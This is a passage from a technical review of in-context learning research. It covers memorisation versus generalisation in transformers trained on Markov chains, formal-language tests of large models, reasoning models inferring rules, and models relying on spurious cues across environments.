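A Markov chain is a table that gives the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. Markov chains are closer to ordinary text than linear functions are, because the model predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of chains with ten symbols each.

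The transformers used four strategies. Two memorise the training chains and two generalise to new ones. In each pair, one strategy is based only on how often single symbols occur, while the other is based on which symbol follows which.

Suppose a model has stored two chains with the symbols A and B. In chain X, the symbol changes 90% of the time, and in chain Y it changes 10% of the time. The prompt is "A A B A A B A A". The table shows the probability each strategy assigns to B as the next symbol, leaving out the small corrections an ideal predictor would make for short sequences.

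| Strategy | Reasoning | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single symbols | Two of the eight symbols are B | 25% |
| Generalise from pairs | B followed two of the five earlier As | 40% |
| Memorise, using single symbols | X and Y both produce equal numbers of As and Bs, so each is equally likely | 50% |
| Memorise, using pairs | X is nine times as likely as Y to produce these pairs | 82% |

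If the sequence came from chain X, the true probability is 90%, and the last strategy gives the closest estimate after only eight symbols. If it came from a new chain, the second strategy gets more accurate as the sequence grows, while the last strategy can only mix the two stored chains.

Early in training, nearly all the models generalised from single symbols. Models trained on few chains later switched to memorising, first with single symbols and then gradually with pairs. Models trained on many chains switched abruptly to generalising from pairs.

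### The circuits for estimating and retrieving

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues disabled one connection between the model's parts at a time and measured how much its predictions changed. The circuit that generalises from pairs is a form of induction head. At the final A, it attends to every position that came after an A. In the example, those positions hold A, B, A, B and A, so averaging them gives B a 40% probability. The circuit works for any chain because it takes the probabilities from the prompt.

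The circuit that memorises using pairs has three steps:

1. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a pattern of activity.
2. The second layer's attention averages these patterns over the whole sequence. The average is called a task vector, and it indicates which stored chain the sequence came from.
3. The second layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, combines the task vector with the current symbol and produces the stored probabilities.

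In symbols, the task vector φ is

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the symbol at position i and λ is the pattern for a pair. The prediction depends only on φ and the current symbol. When the researchers took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model read another's, the model predicted with the first chain's probabilities. This resembles the effect of function vectors in pretrained models.

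However, in a simplified version of the circuit trained on enough different chains, the task vector could also carry the information needed to predict a new chain. To do this, it had to contain at least about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of the ten symbols. Evidence that a large model compresses its examples into one vector therefore doesn't show whether it retrieved the task or learned it.

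### Why generalisation can appear and then vanish

A model's strategy depends on the number of training chains, and Gibson and colleagues estimate two thresholds, the first at about 94 chains. Models trained on fewer chains than this memorise without ever generalising from pairs, while in models trained on more, the induction head forms first.

The first threshold depends on timing. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Once one circuit predicts better than the other, the model's output relies on it more, and further training mostly improves that circuit. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the random starting weights. In 64 runs with 94 chains, the induction head either formed early or had not formed after 50,000 training steps.

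The researchers tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by telling the model which chain each sequence came from raised the threshold about tenfold. The first change did not alter the architecture or the data, so it is strong evidence that timing matters.

When the number of training chains is between the first threshold and a second one at about 7,000, a model learns to generalise to new chains, then loses the ability with continued training. The induction head forms first, but the model later shifts to memorised chains because recognising one takes fewer symbols than estimating a new chain, which lowers the training error. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* reported the same rise and fall in generalisation with 16 linear rules.

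The ability lasts longer with more chains. The time before it disappears grows roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it should last about four times as long with 5,000 chains as with 3,000. Above 7,000, the model apparently can't store the chains well enough for memorising to be worthwhile. In the simplified circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into probabilities cut the threshold tenfold, which supports this explanation. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a second method based on the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000.

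Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a more general explanation, in which the strategy that wins depends on its training error and its complexity. They treat the model's prediction as a mixture of the memorising and generalising predictors, with odds given by

log(odds of memorising) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. ΔC is a penalty for the memorising predictor's greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run each predictor. They fitted the formula to trained models to get α, γ and a third number used in calculating ΔC.

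At the start of training, the first term is close to zero, so the penalty favours the simpler, generalising predictor. The first term grows during training, and memorising can take over. Adding tasks increases the penalty, because the memorising predictor has to store them, and reduces ΔL, because a large set of stored tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general method. Both changes delay the switch. For example, if α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the penalty is 20, the odds become even when √N is 200, which is after 40,000 steps. If the penalty doubles to 40, the switch happens after 160,000 steps.

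Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear functions, on a classification task, and on a game in which the model sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear functions (1 would be a perfect match). Models with wider feed-forward networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more. They did not test the four Markov-chain strategies, though they expect the method to extend to them.

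Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, predict the timing without fitting any numbers to the trained models. Their task is the urn game with words in place of balls. Each document has a topic, which is a set of word probabilities, and every word in it is drawn independently from that topic. For a new topic, the best estimate of a word's probability is

(times the word has appeared + 1) / (words so far + vocabulary size)

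The amount of data needed to learn this general rule depends on the vocabulary size and the length of the documents, but not on the number of topics. To specialise in the training topics, a model needs more training words than the number of topics times the vocabulary size. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, that is 16,384 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics doubles this figure, so the general rule remains the better choice for longer. One-layer transformers matched both predictions closely.

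The studies disagree about whether enough variety in the training tasks makes generalisation permanent. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold for task variety, more training only brought the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising in the urn game even with many tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that memorising must eventually replace the general method as the data grows, unless the model's size or the length of training prevents it. A limit on model size could explain both the second Markov-chain threshold and the finding that larger models need more training rules before they generalise. A very slow drift may not matter in practice, because training ends first.

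### What carries over to large language models

These experiments show that a transformer can apply a method it learned in training to rules far from any it trained on, which is task learning in Lin and Lee's sense. But the new rules always belonged to a family used in training, so the results are no evidence that a transformer could fit a new kind of function.

Some of the same mechanisms, including induction heads and function vectors, also appear in pretrained language models. Variety in training also helps on tasks other than linear functions and Markov chains, as in Li and Webb's experiments on ABA patterns.

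The thresholds don't carry over to large language models, since they changed with noise, model size and the type of function even in these simple experiments. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large body of text, and there is no obvious way to measure the angle between tasks such as translating a sentence and sorting a list. We therefore can't say which side of a threshold a large language model is on. Larger models memorised more when the training tasks stayed the same, but developers of large language models usually increase the amount and variety of data when they increase model size.

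It is also unclear whether large models lose general abilities as they train for longer. The small models lost theirs because they trained repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks, and memorised answers eventually worked better than a general method. Text contains many rare tasks, which a model may not see often enough to memorise. Azizian and Hasan suggest that a training mixture with many rare tasks could improve in-context learning but require more data to generalise well. They tested this only on numerical tasks.

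The small models also had to answer in a single pass, and their prompts contained no spurious cues. A large model that reasons before answering could write down the equations from the two-dimensional example and solve them, even if its immediate guess was biased towards familiar rules.

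## Formal-language tasks whose test questions differ from the examples

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 0s. Researchers can use formal languages to test large pretrained models with some of the control they have over small ones. They can generate as many strings as they like, calculate the right answers, and choose how far the test questions differ from the examples. But they can't rule out that a model's training data included a similar rule.

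*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tests how well in-context learning works when test questions differ from the examples. It uses 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE.

### A definition of learning

De Wynter adapts a definition from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees labelled examples from a distribution P, then has to label new inputs from another distribution Q. It has learned the task if

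Pr(error on Q ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − γ

Here the error is the share of wrong labels, ε is the highest acceptable error, and γ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of getting at least 90% of the labels right. The correct rule is the same under P and Q, so this is a query shift, unlike the task shifts in the experiments with small transformers. The definition doesn't require the learner to change its weights, so a model that only reads examples in its prompt can qualify.

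De Wynter requires the condition to hold for every test distribution Q, which is stricter than standard PAC learning, where the test inputs come from the same distribution P as the examples. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out any learner that reliably gets even one input wrong, because Q could consist of that input alone. Few practical learners would pass, so it is more useful to ask how quickly accuracy falls as Q moves away from P.

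A random generator produces the strings for each task. De Wynter measures the gap between P and Q as

δ = ‖P − Q‖∞

which is the largest difference between any probability in P and the matching one in Q. Suppose the generator follows a 0 with a 1 10% of the time in the examples and 55% of the time in the test. If no other probability changes by more, the gap is 0.45. The study used gaps of 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85.

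### The tasks and prompts

In the parity task, the model has to decide whether a string has an even number of 0s. A person can do this by reading from left to right and remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. For 00101, the count starts as even, becomes odd at the first 0, even at the second and odd at the third, and the 1s change nothing, so the answer is no. The rule is simple, but changing any single digit reverses the answer, so the model can't reliably copy the answer from a very similar example.

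In the vending machine tasks, a biscuit costs 20, a coffee 15 and a soda 25. For the sequence "+10, +15, biscuit, +10", the balance goes from 0 to 10, 25, 5 and then 15. The model checks a proposed final balance in one version and calculates the balance itself in the other.

The table gives percentage accuracy on all nine tasks. Each average is for the combination of prompt and number of examples that worked best across the models, and three of the averages leave out at least one model that ran out of tokens. De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the strings to detect memorised answers, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95%.

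| Task | What the model has to do | Best average | Best single model | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Decide whether the number of 0s is even | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Pattern matching | Decide whether a string contains "abcabb" | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Reversal | Decide whether the second part is the first part backwards | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Stack | Check the result of adding and removing symbols at the end of a string | 73 | 92 | 72 |
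| Vending machine, checking | Check the final balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Vending machine, calculating | Calculate the final balance | 16 | 20 | – |
| Maze, completing | Decide whether some moves fill a gap in a path | 77 | 83 | – |
| Maze, solving | Decide whether some moves lead from start to exit | 63 | 70 | – |
| Hamiltonian path | Decide whether a path visits every point in a network exactly once | 89 | 93 | – |

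Each prompt contained between 0 and 100 examples, in one of these styles:

- Examples only, with no instructions.
- A description of the task in English.
- A description plus the code that generates the strings.
- Instructions that the model itself had improved through trial and error (automatic prompt optimisation).
- Chain of thought, with the reasoning steps written out in each example.
- Nonsense, with sentences such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus" in place of the description.

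The descriptions contain the rule. For parity, for example, the rule is that the label is 1 if the number of 0s is even. Prompts with a description therefore mainly test whether a model can apply a rule it is given, while the examples-only and nonsense prompts require it to infer the rule from the examples.

### More examples, and which ones

Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than in a typical few-shot prompt. Part of the improvement came from models learning how to format their answers. On the maze-completing task, prompts with two examples and no instructions averaged 9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. De Wynter's software often couldn't read the replies to such prompts and counted them as wrong. With 100 examples, the average rose to 77%.

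The nonsense prompts provide the best evidence that the models also learned something about the tasks. Accuracy with these prompts began near zero, but with 50 to 100 examples it reached 80% on parity, the same as with the best ordinary prompt, and 92% on pattern matching. It remained below that of the best ordinary prompt on stack (56% against 73%) and Hamiltonian paths (68% against 89%).

A simple formula explains why instructions matter less as examples accumulate. If the instruction and the examples each provide separate evidence about the answer, then

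P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(answer) × P(instruction | answer) × P(example 1 | answer) × P(example 2 | answer) × …

The instruction contributes one factor to the odds, and 100 examples contribute 100. Suppose the instruction favours one answer by 10 to 1 and each example favours the other by 1.1 to 1. The combined odds are about even after 25 examples, and after 100 they favour the examples' answer by more than 1,000 to 1.

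The order of the examples made little difference. GPT-4o averaged 48% whether or not their order was fixed, but 43% when each question came with a new random set of examples. It also did as well or better when all the examples had the same label. This is unsurprising when the prompt contains the rule, but GPT-4o's average with examples alone was also about the same (48%, compared with 47% for a shuffled mixture of labels). Examples with only one label don't show which strings should get the other, so it is unclear what GPT-4o was learning from them.

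De Wynter also reports that conventional methods beat the language models' average on half of the tasks. The table gives results for conventional methods on only five tasks, and they beat that average on three. A small neural network did so on parity, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar stored strings) on reversal, and a decision tree on checking the vending machine. These methods trained on 2,000 examples, at least 20 times as many as a prompt contained. The best language model beat them on every task except parity.

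### What happens as the questions move away

Accuracy generally fell as the gap between P and Q grew. The next table gives averages over all tasks, models and numbers of examples. The last column shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from one test set to the next as the gap widens.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without unreadable replies (%) | Change per test set |
|---|---|---|---|
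| Examples only | 43 | 53 | −0.4 |
| Description | 53 | 56 | −0.5 |
| Description and code | 53 | 58 | −0.5 |
| Automatically optimised | 52 | 57 | −0.5 |
| Chain of thought | 46 | 56 | −1.4 |

Over the whole range, scores fell by about 6 points with chain of thought and about 2 with the other prompting styles. With GPT-4o, the drop for chain of thought was about 11 points. De Wynter describes both chain of thought and automatically optimised prompts as especially brittle, but on average scores fell no more with optimised prompts than with ordinary descriptions.

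The fall may be due more to longer inputs than to unfamiliar strings. In most tasks, the test inputs that differed more from the examples were also longer. The average reversal string grew from 86 to 567 characters, and reversal had the steepest fall of any task. The conventional methods also got worse, except on parity, where the strings stayed at about 17 characters. De Wynter attributes the conventional methods' decline to input length, which could also explain the language models' decline.

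A limit on reply length may also explain why chain of thought did so badly on pattern matching, a task that the models could otherwise solve. A model could write at most 1,024 tokens, and the worked examples for this task use roughly 20 tokens for every character of the string, so a model that copied their format would reach the limit after about 50 characters. The average string had 40 characters with no gap and 179 with the largest gap. When de Wynter left out unreadable replies, chain of thought's average rose by 10 points and its sensitivity to the shift became hard to see. De Wynter treats this as a reason to count those replies, but it also suggests that much of the fall came from failing to finish or format an answer.

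### Is next-token prediction to blame?

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, and attributes the weakness to autoregression, predicting one token at a time and adding it to the input. On this view, a model picks up statistical regularities in the prompt, including spurious cues, instead of the relations that define the task. One argument for this is that the differences among models and among prompts shrank as examples were added, which suggests a shared cause. Another is that accuracy varied widely between tasks that the same kind of simple machine can solve, such as pattern matching and maze solving, which differed by 31 points.

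But those two tasks may simply differ in difficulty, since one involves finding six letters in a string and the other involves following a route through a maze of more than 400 characters. The study also includes no language model that works without next-token prediction, so it can't separate the effect of autoregression from the effects of training, model size or answer length. An untrained copy of a small Qwen model, which also predicts one token at a time, scored zero on all five tasks it was tested on. The ability therefore depends on training, and better training might improve it.

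All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and without chain-of-thought prompting they could write only three tokens per answer. De Wynter excluded reasoning models because users can't control their chain of thought, but predicted that such models would do better while still struggling with complex tasks and with questions that differ from the examples.

### Tests with reasoning models

Early reasoning models made progress on similar tasks but did not master them. In *InductionBench*, Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of strings and asked for the rules that turn one into the other. For example, if "ba" becomes "bb", the rule could be that "a" changes to "b" after a "b" in the input, or after a "b" in the output. The string "baa" distinguishes the two rules, since the first gives "bba" and the second gives "bbb". The examples given to the models always contained enough information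 to identify the rules.

On problems with three rules and four letters, OpenAI's o3-mini found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules, depending on the type of rule, while models without extended reasoning found at most 23%. But o3-mini's full set of rules reproduced all the examples in only 10% to 30% of problems, and the other models' rules did so in none.

Hua and colleagues found that adding new examples made the models less likely to produce a set of rules that fit every example, while repeating old examples did much less harm. De Wynter found that more examples help, but scored each answer separately instead of requiring one set of rules to fit them all. A list of special cases might fit a small set of strings and then fail when another is added.

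*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests whether models fail because they don't know what kind of rule to look for. Each problem uses a randomly generated machine with three internal states that reads the letters a, b and c and outputs 0 or 1 after each letter. For example, a machine that outputs 1 when the number of a's so far is even would turn "abcab" into "a0b0c0a1b1". The model sees 29 letters with their outputs and has to predict the output for the 30th.

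An n-gram model, which finds where the last few symbols appeared earlier in the sequence and copies what followed, scored up to 93.5%. Without an explanation of the task, GPT-5 scored 83.6% and o3-mini 74.7%. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the outputs, GPT-5 scored 96.7%, about the same as an exhaustive search through all such machines. GPT-5 still had to work out which machine it was, so without the explanation it had probably struggled to identify the kind of rule.

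The explanation was less useful in a second task, where the model had to complete a string so that the machine would accept it. GPT-5's score fell from 78% to 66% with a direct explanation, but rose to 88% when the same information was presented as a puzzle about rooms and portals. These figures come from only 30 machines. Gupta and colleagues argue that next-token prediction is not what limits the language models, because transformers can represent the n-gram models that outperform them.

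The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from changing how much a single model reasons. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer hidden regular expressions from random strings, each labeled as matching or not matching. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, a(b|c)* describes an a followed by any number of b's and c's. The star means repetition, and problems get harder when one repetition sits inside another.

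This table gives the percentage of 21 expressions that GPT-5.4 recovered at each level of difficulty, with one run per expression.

| GPT-5.4 setting | One level of repetition | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort | 38 | 14 | 14 |
| Highest reasoning effort | 91 | 71 | 75 |
| Medium, with counterexamples | 91 | 48 | 57 |
| Highest, with counterexamples | 100 | 95 | 86 |

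Both settings use next-token prediction and the same limit on output length, so next-token prediction can't explain the low scores at medium effort. An answer counts as correct only if it describes exactly the same set of strings as the hidden expression. Software that applies a correct answer will classify every string correctly, whatever distribution the string comes from, so the answer satisfies even the literal version of de Wynter's definition.

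The last two rows come from a system that compares the model's guess with the hidden expression and returns strings that only one of them matches. If the answer is a(b|c)* and the model guesses ab*, "ac" would show the mistake. The system also prompts the model to reflect on its errors and repair expressions that don't fit the examples, so the improvement is not due to better examples alone. With a smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, Liu and colleagues kept those steps and changed only the form of the counterexamples. On expressions with two levels of repetition, success rose from 48% to 86% when each counterexample represented a group of similar strings. How informative the examples are can therefore matter more than how many there are, but choosing them this way requires a teacher that can check the model's guess.

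Unlike de Wynter, none of these studies moved the test questions gradually away from the examples. They show that reasoning models can recover exact rules that would hold however much the test questions differed from the examples, but not how reliably the same models would apply those rules themselves to much longer strings.

### Examples in the prompt or in the weights

The results so far don't show whether a model would learn more from the same examples through fine-tuning than through in-context learning. To compare the two methods fairly, Ghosh and colleagues had to measure more than the probability a model gives to valid strings. The probability of almost valid strings also rises, and the two methods use different prompts and weights.

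They therefore tested whether a model could tell valid strings from invalid ones. In one of their languages, a section of a string can consist of 65 or 645, then 987 or 87, then 31 or 123, so 6598731 is a valid section and 6598721 is not. The researchers made each invalid string by changing one token in a valid string and checking that the result broke the grammar. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen valid string a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

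With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought all 18 models above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, while Llama 3 averaged 0.59, below the older Llama 2 at 0.77. For most models, fine-tuning's advantage over in-context learning grew with the number of examples, but in-context learning came close to fine-tuning in Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Repeating the examples in the prompt made in-context learning worse.

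With few examples, the two methods tended to do well or poorly on the same strings, but this correlation usually weakened as the number of examples grew and both methods improved.

The researchers tested generalisation outside the training language by changing one to five of its grammar rules. The two methods tied, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. Unlike in de Wynter's query shift, the rules themselves change, and the model sees no examples of the new ones. A model that had learned the original language perfectly should reject strings that break its rules, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model learned that language badly.

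Fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt may not tie on ordinary text. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalised better to different test data, though Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the dataset in training. Their models had at most 13 billion weights and no instruction training. The test on formal languages measured the probabilities the models gave to strings, so the models could not reason about the grammar first.

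## Examples whose cues fail in a new environment

De Wynter suspected that models pick up spurious cues from their examples. Other researchers test for this directly by giving a learner examples in which an irrelevant feature usually agrees with the right answer, then changing the environment so that it no longer does. This change shows whether the learner has picked the wrong rule, whereas moving a rule to a new application or robot in ICLWorld mainly made the rule harder to carry out.

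Suppose circles are labelled A and squares are labelled B. The ten demonstrations are five red circles, four blue squares and one red square. Shape predicts all ten labels, while the colour rule "red is A, blue is B" predicts all but the red square's. In the next environment, most circles are blue and most squares are red.

| Object | Where it appears | Right label | Answer from colour | Answer from shape |
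|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Five demonstrations | A | A | A |
| Blue square | Four demonstrations | B | B | B |
| Red square | One demonstration | B | A | B |
| Blue circle | New environment | A | B | A |
| Red square | New environment | B | A | B |

If colour matches the label for only one object in ten in the new environment, a learner that follows colour falls from 90% to 10% accuracy, which is much worse than guessing. A learner that follows shape stays at 100%.

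The red square is the only demonstration that contradicts the colour rule. It is enough to reject that rule if every label is correct. But if labels are sometimes wrong, the red square could be a mislabelled A, and both rules remain possible.

### Invariant learning

Coloured MNIST, a standard test that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, has this kind of uncertainty. The learner sees handwritten digits in red or green and decides whether each is at least five. In the version that *GRIT* (2025) describes, a random 25% of the labels are wrong. The colour doesn't match the label 10% of the time in one training environment, 20% in another, and 90% in the test. The table shows the percentage of labels that each feature predicts correctly, for a learner that never misreads a digit.

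| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Digit | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Colour is the better predictor in both training environments, so training for accuracy favours it. However, colour's accuracy differs between the two, while the digit's accuracy stays the same. Invariant learning is the search for features whose link to the answer holds in every environment. It usually requires data from at least two environments, because you can't tell from one whether a link is stable.

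Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024), in *Context is Environment*, write the goal as

h* = argmin_h max_e R_e(h)

where R_e(h) is the error of predictor h in environment e. This means choosing the predictor whose error in its worst environment is lowest. Over all three environments in the table, colour's worst error is 90% and the digit's is 25%, so the digit is the better choice. But over the two training environments alone, colour's worst error is only 20%. A learner that never sees the test environment therefore has to look for stability as well as low error.

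Learning to ignore cues that change between environments is hard in practice. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ordinary training scored 27% on coloured digits after the colours reversed. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, scored lower. The best method scored 45%, still worse than guessing. Discarding everything that varies may also be a mistake. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) got better results on coloured digits by modelling the differences between environments instead of removing them.

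These methods adjust a model's weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has to use its prompt and what it learned earlier to identify which features are stable.

### Does context help or mislead?

*In-Context Adaptation* defines reasoning as adapting learned knowledge to a new environment, given a few demonstrations from it. Its benchmark adapts a test from invariant learning. Transformers trained by next-token prediction were prone to relying on spurious correlations and failed to reason effectively in unfamiliar environments. The paper proposes Adaptive Context Engineering, which reconstructs the context to encourage the model to adapt what it knows. This method improved results significantly, which suggests that at least part of the problem lies in how the context presents the evidence.

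*Context is Environment* gives more reason for optimism. Gupta and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of inputs, with each sequence drawn from a single environment. The model predicted a label for each input and could use the earlier inputs, but not their labels. At test time, it received a sequence from a new environment. Earlier inputs can help even without labels. For example, a vertical stroke could be the digit 1 or the letter l, and other characters by the same writer may help settle which it is.

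On handwriting from new writers, ordinary training scored 79% on average and 59% for the hardest writer. The new method scored about the same with no earlier inputs, but 87% and 69% with 25 of them. On tumour detection at a new hospital, the new method scored 92% with no earlier inputs, against 69% for ordinary training. Its score was slightly lower (91%) with 100 earlier inputs, so the improvement didn't depend on context at test time. Training with context had apparently helped the model learn better features.

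Gupta and colleagues also argue that adapting to an environment can itself be an invariant rule. Suppose

y = x₁ + μ + noise

where μ is the average of a second feature, x₂, in the current environment. If x₁ is 3, the answer is about 13 where μ is 10 and about 3 where μ is 0. A predictor that sees only one input can't tell whether its x₂ is typical. A predictor that also sees earlier inputs can estimate μ and apply the same formula everywhere.

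The two papers reach different conclusions about how well in-context learning copes with a new environment, but they tested different changes. Gupta and colleagues changed how the inputs looked, using new handwriting, rotated digits, damaged images or a different hospital, and left changes in the correlation between a feature and the label to later work. Their contexts also contained no labels, so a model couldn't learn from them that red usually goes with A. *In-Context Adaptation* used demonstrations and a benchmark from invariant learning, where such correlations are the main concern. Both results can therefore be right, because context can show a model what its environment looks like without showing which features reliably predict the label. Gupta and colleagues warned that in-context learners might "zoom-in" on spurious correlations.

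Relying on a cue hurts accuracy most when the demonstrations and the question come from different environments. If all ten demonstrations had come from the new environment, a learner that follows colour would have inferred "blue is A" and scored 90% there.

### Training a model to resist a cue

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train a transformer not to rely on misleading cues in its examples. The main dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training pictures, land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. An existing vision network converted each picture into 768 numbers, and a transformer with 80 million weights learned to classify a new picture after seeing up to 512 labelled ones.

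The standard method, which trains the model to predict every label in a sequence, caused two problems. The task was always the same, so the model memorised it and ignored the examples, scoring 87% with four examples and 85% with 512. The background also predicted the label throughout each training sequence, so nothing discouraged the model from using the background.

The researchers made two changes:

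- They shuffled the order of the 768 numbers differently for each training sequence. A memorised rule no longer worked, so the model had to use the examples.
- After each labelled picture, they inserted a question about another picture, drawn equally from the four combinations of bird and background. The background predicted nothing about these questions, so relying on it raised the training error. They also blocked attention to the questions, so that one question could not affect later answers.

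The vision network captured birds much better than backgrounds, so the background was a weak cue. The researchers therefore made a second dataset by adding a strong background signal to each list of numbers. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy with 512 examples on the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate.

| Method | Original dataset | Strong background cue |
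|---|---|---|
| Standard in-context training | 85 | 82 |
| Standard, with shuffling | 93 | 77 |
| Balanced questions and shuffling | 92 | 90 |
| Ordinary training on the 512 examples | 88 | 76 |
| GroupDRO | 91 | 87 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93 | 71 |

GroupDRO is a training method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group. With the strong cue, the new method beat it by 3 points and beat standard training with shuffling by 13. The gain was larger in a task about hair colour, where the person's sex was the cue and the balanced questions raised accuracy on the worst group from 26% to 68%.

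However, the model had learned to ignore one background signal, not to detect cues in general. When the researchers tested the model trained on the original dataset with the strong cue, it got every picture with the usual background right and every picture with the unusual one wrong. When they asked it to name the background instead, so that the bird became the cue, its accuracy on the worst group was 9%. It still learned unfamiliar classification tasks well if they contained no spurious cue, scoring 99.7% on pairs of bird species after 100 examples.

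To teach a more general skill, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained on many pairs of animal and plant categories. For a minority of the examples, they replaced some of the numbers representing the picture with those of an example from the other category, using a different set of numbers each time. The best version, which also received labels for the cue, reached 99% on the minority examples of unseen categories, but the test was easy, since standard training with shuffling reached 98%. The same model scored 92% on the worst group in Waterbirds with 256 examples, but only 2% with the strong cue, where GroupDRO scored 79%. It worked with an added background signal only up to about 40% of the average size of a picture's own numbers.

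*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a similar limit in Gemma and Llama models, in tests that included misleading few-shot prompts. Consistency training made the models follow cues less often, but it did not teach them which cues to follow.

### When more examples make the problem worse

*Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that read rows of a table and predict a number for a new row. In its motivating example, a hospital measurement combines a patient's true health with an artefact of the hospital's equipment. Patients' backgrounds affect how well they recover and which ward they enter, and the ward affects the artefact. The artefact therefore predicts recovery in that hospital without causing it, and stops being reliable in a hospital with different equipment.

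The cause and the cue belong to one measured variable but occupy separate numbers within it:

X = [C; αS; η]

C is the patient's health, S is the artefact, α is the strength of the artefact in the measurement, and η is noise. (If the measurement added C and S into a single number, the learner would have to give both the same weight, and the researchers' test could not tell which one it relied on.)

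For a learner that uses ridge regression, with one number each for C and S, the weights are

w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ) and w_S = αρ_S / (α² + λ)

where ρ_C and ρ_S measure how strongly each part goes with recovery, and λ is the penalty on large weights. If ρ_C is 0.3, ρ_S is 0.7, α is 1 and λ is tiny, the weights are about 0.3 and 0.7. The artefact gets some weight whenever ρ_S is not zero, so neither a larger penalty nor more data can remove it.

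To measure reliance on the artefact, Vlontzos and colleagues replaced S with a value from another environment and recorded how much the prediction changed. They did the same for C and divided the first change by the second. A ratio above 1 means the learner relies more on the artefact than on C. The swaps changed S about 1.5 times as much as C, so the formula predicts a ratio of 3.5 in the example above. In experiments, the ratio was 3.6 for ridge regression and 5.8 for TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for in-context learning on tables.

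More examples strengthened whichever part already predicted better. As the number of examples grew from 16 to 512, the ratio for ridge regression rose from 2.0 to 3.5 when the artefact was strong and fell from 1.1 to 0.8 when it was weak. TabPFN showed the same pattern.

The researchers tried two remedies that change only the examples. One takes equal numbers of examples from each environment. The other, called S-swap, adds a copy of each example with the same health and recovery but an artefact from a different environment. For example, a patient who recovered well appears once with one machine's offset and again with another's. The table shows errors in new environments for the strong artefact.

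| Examples in the context | Ridge: reliance | Ridge: error | TabPFN: reliance | TabPFN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3.56 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| Equal numbers from each environment | 1.27 | 3.45 | 2.17 | 3.18 |
| S-swap | 0.93 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 3.54 |

S-swap cut TabPFN's reliance on the artefact by 98.8%, but TabPFN's error rose slightly. For data from human pancreas cells, the researchers had to estimate which part was the artefact and added its link to the outcome themselves. S-swap cut reliance by 89% there, but the error rose much more, from 1.74 to 9.12, which they attribute to swapped examples that resembled no real data. Taking equal numbers of examples from each environment lowered the error in all three tests, though it hardly changed reliance on the artefact in the pancreas data. Lower reliance on a cue therefore doesn't show that a learner's predictions have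 improved.

### Cues in language models

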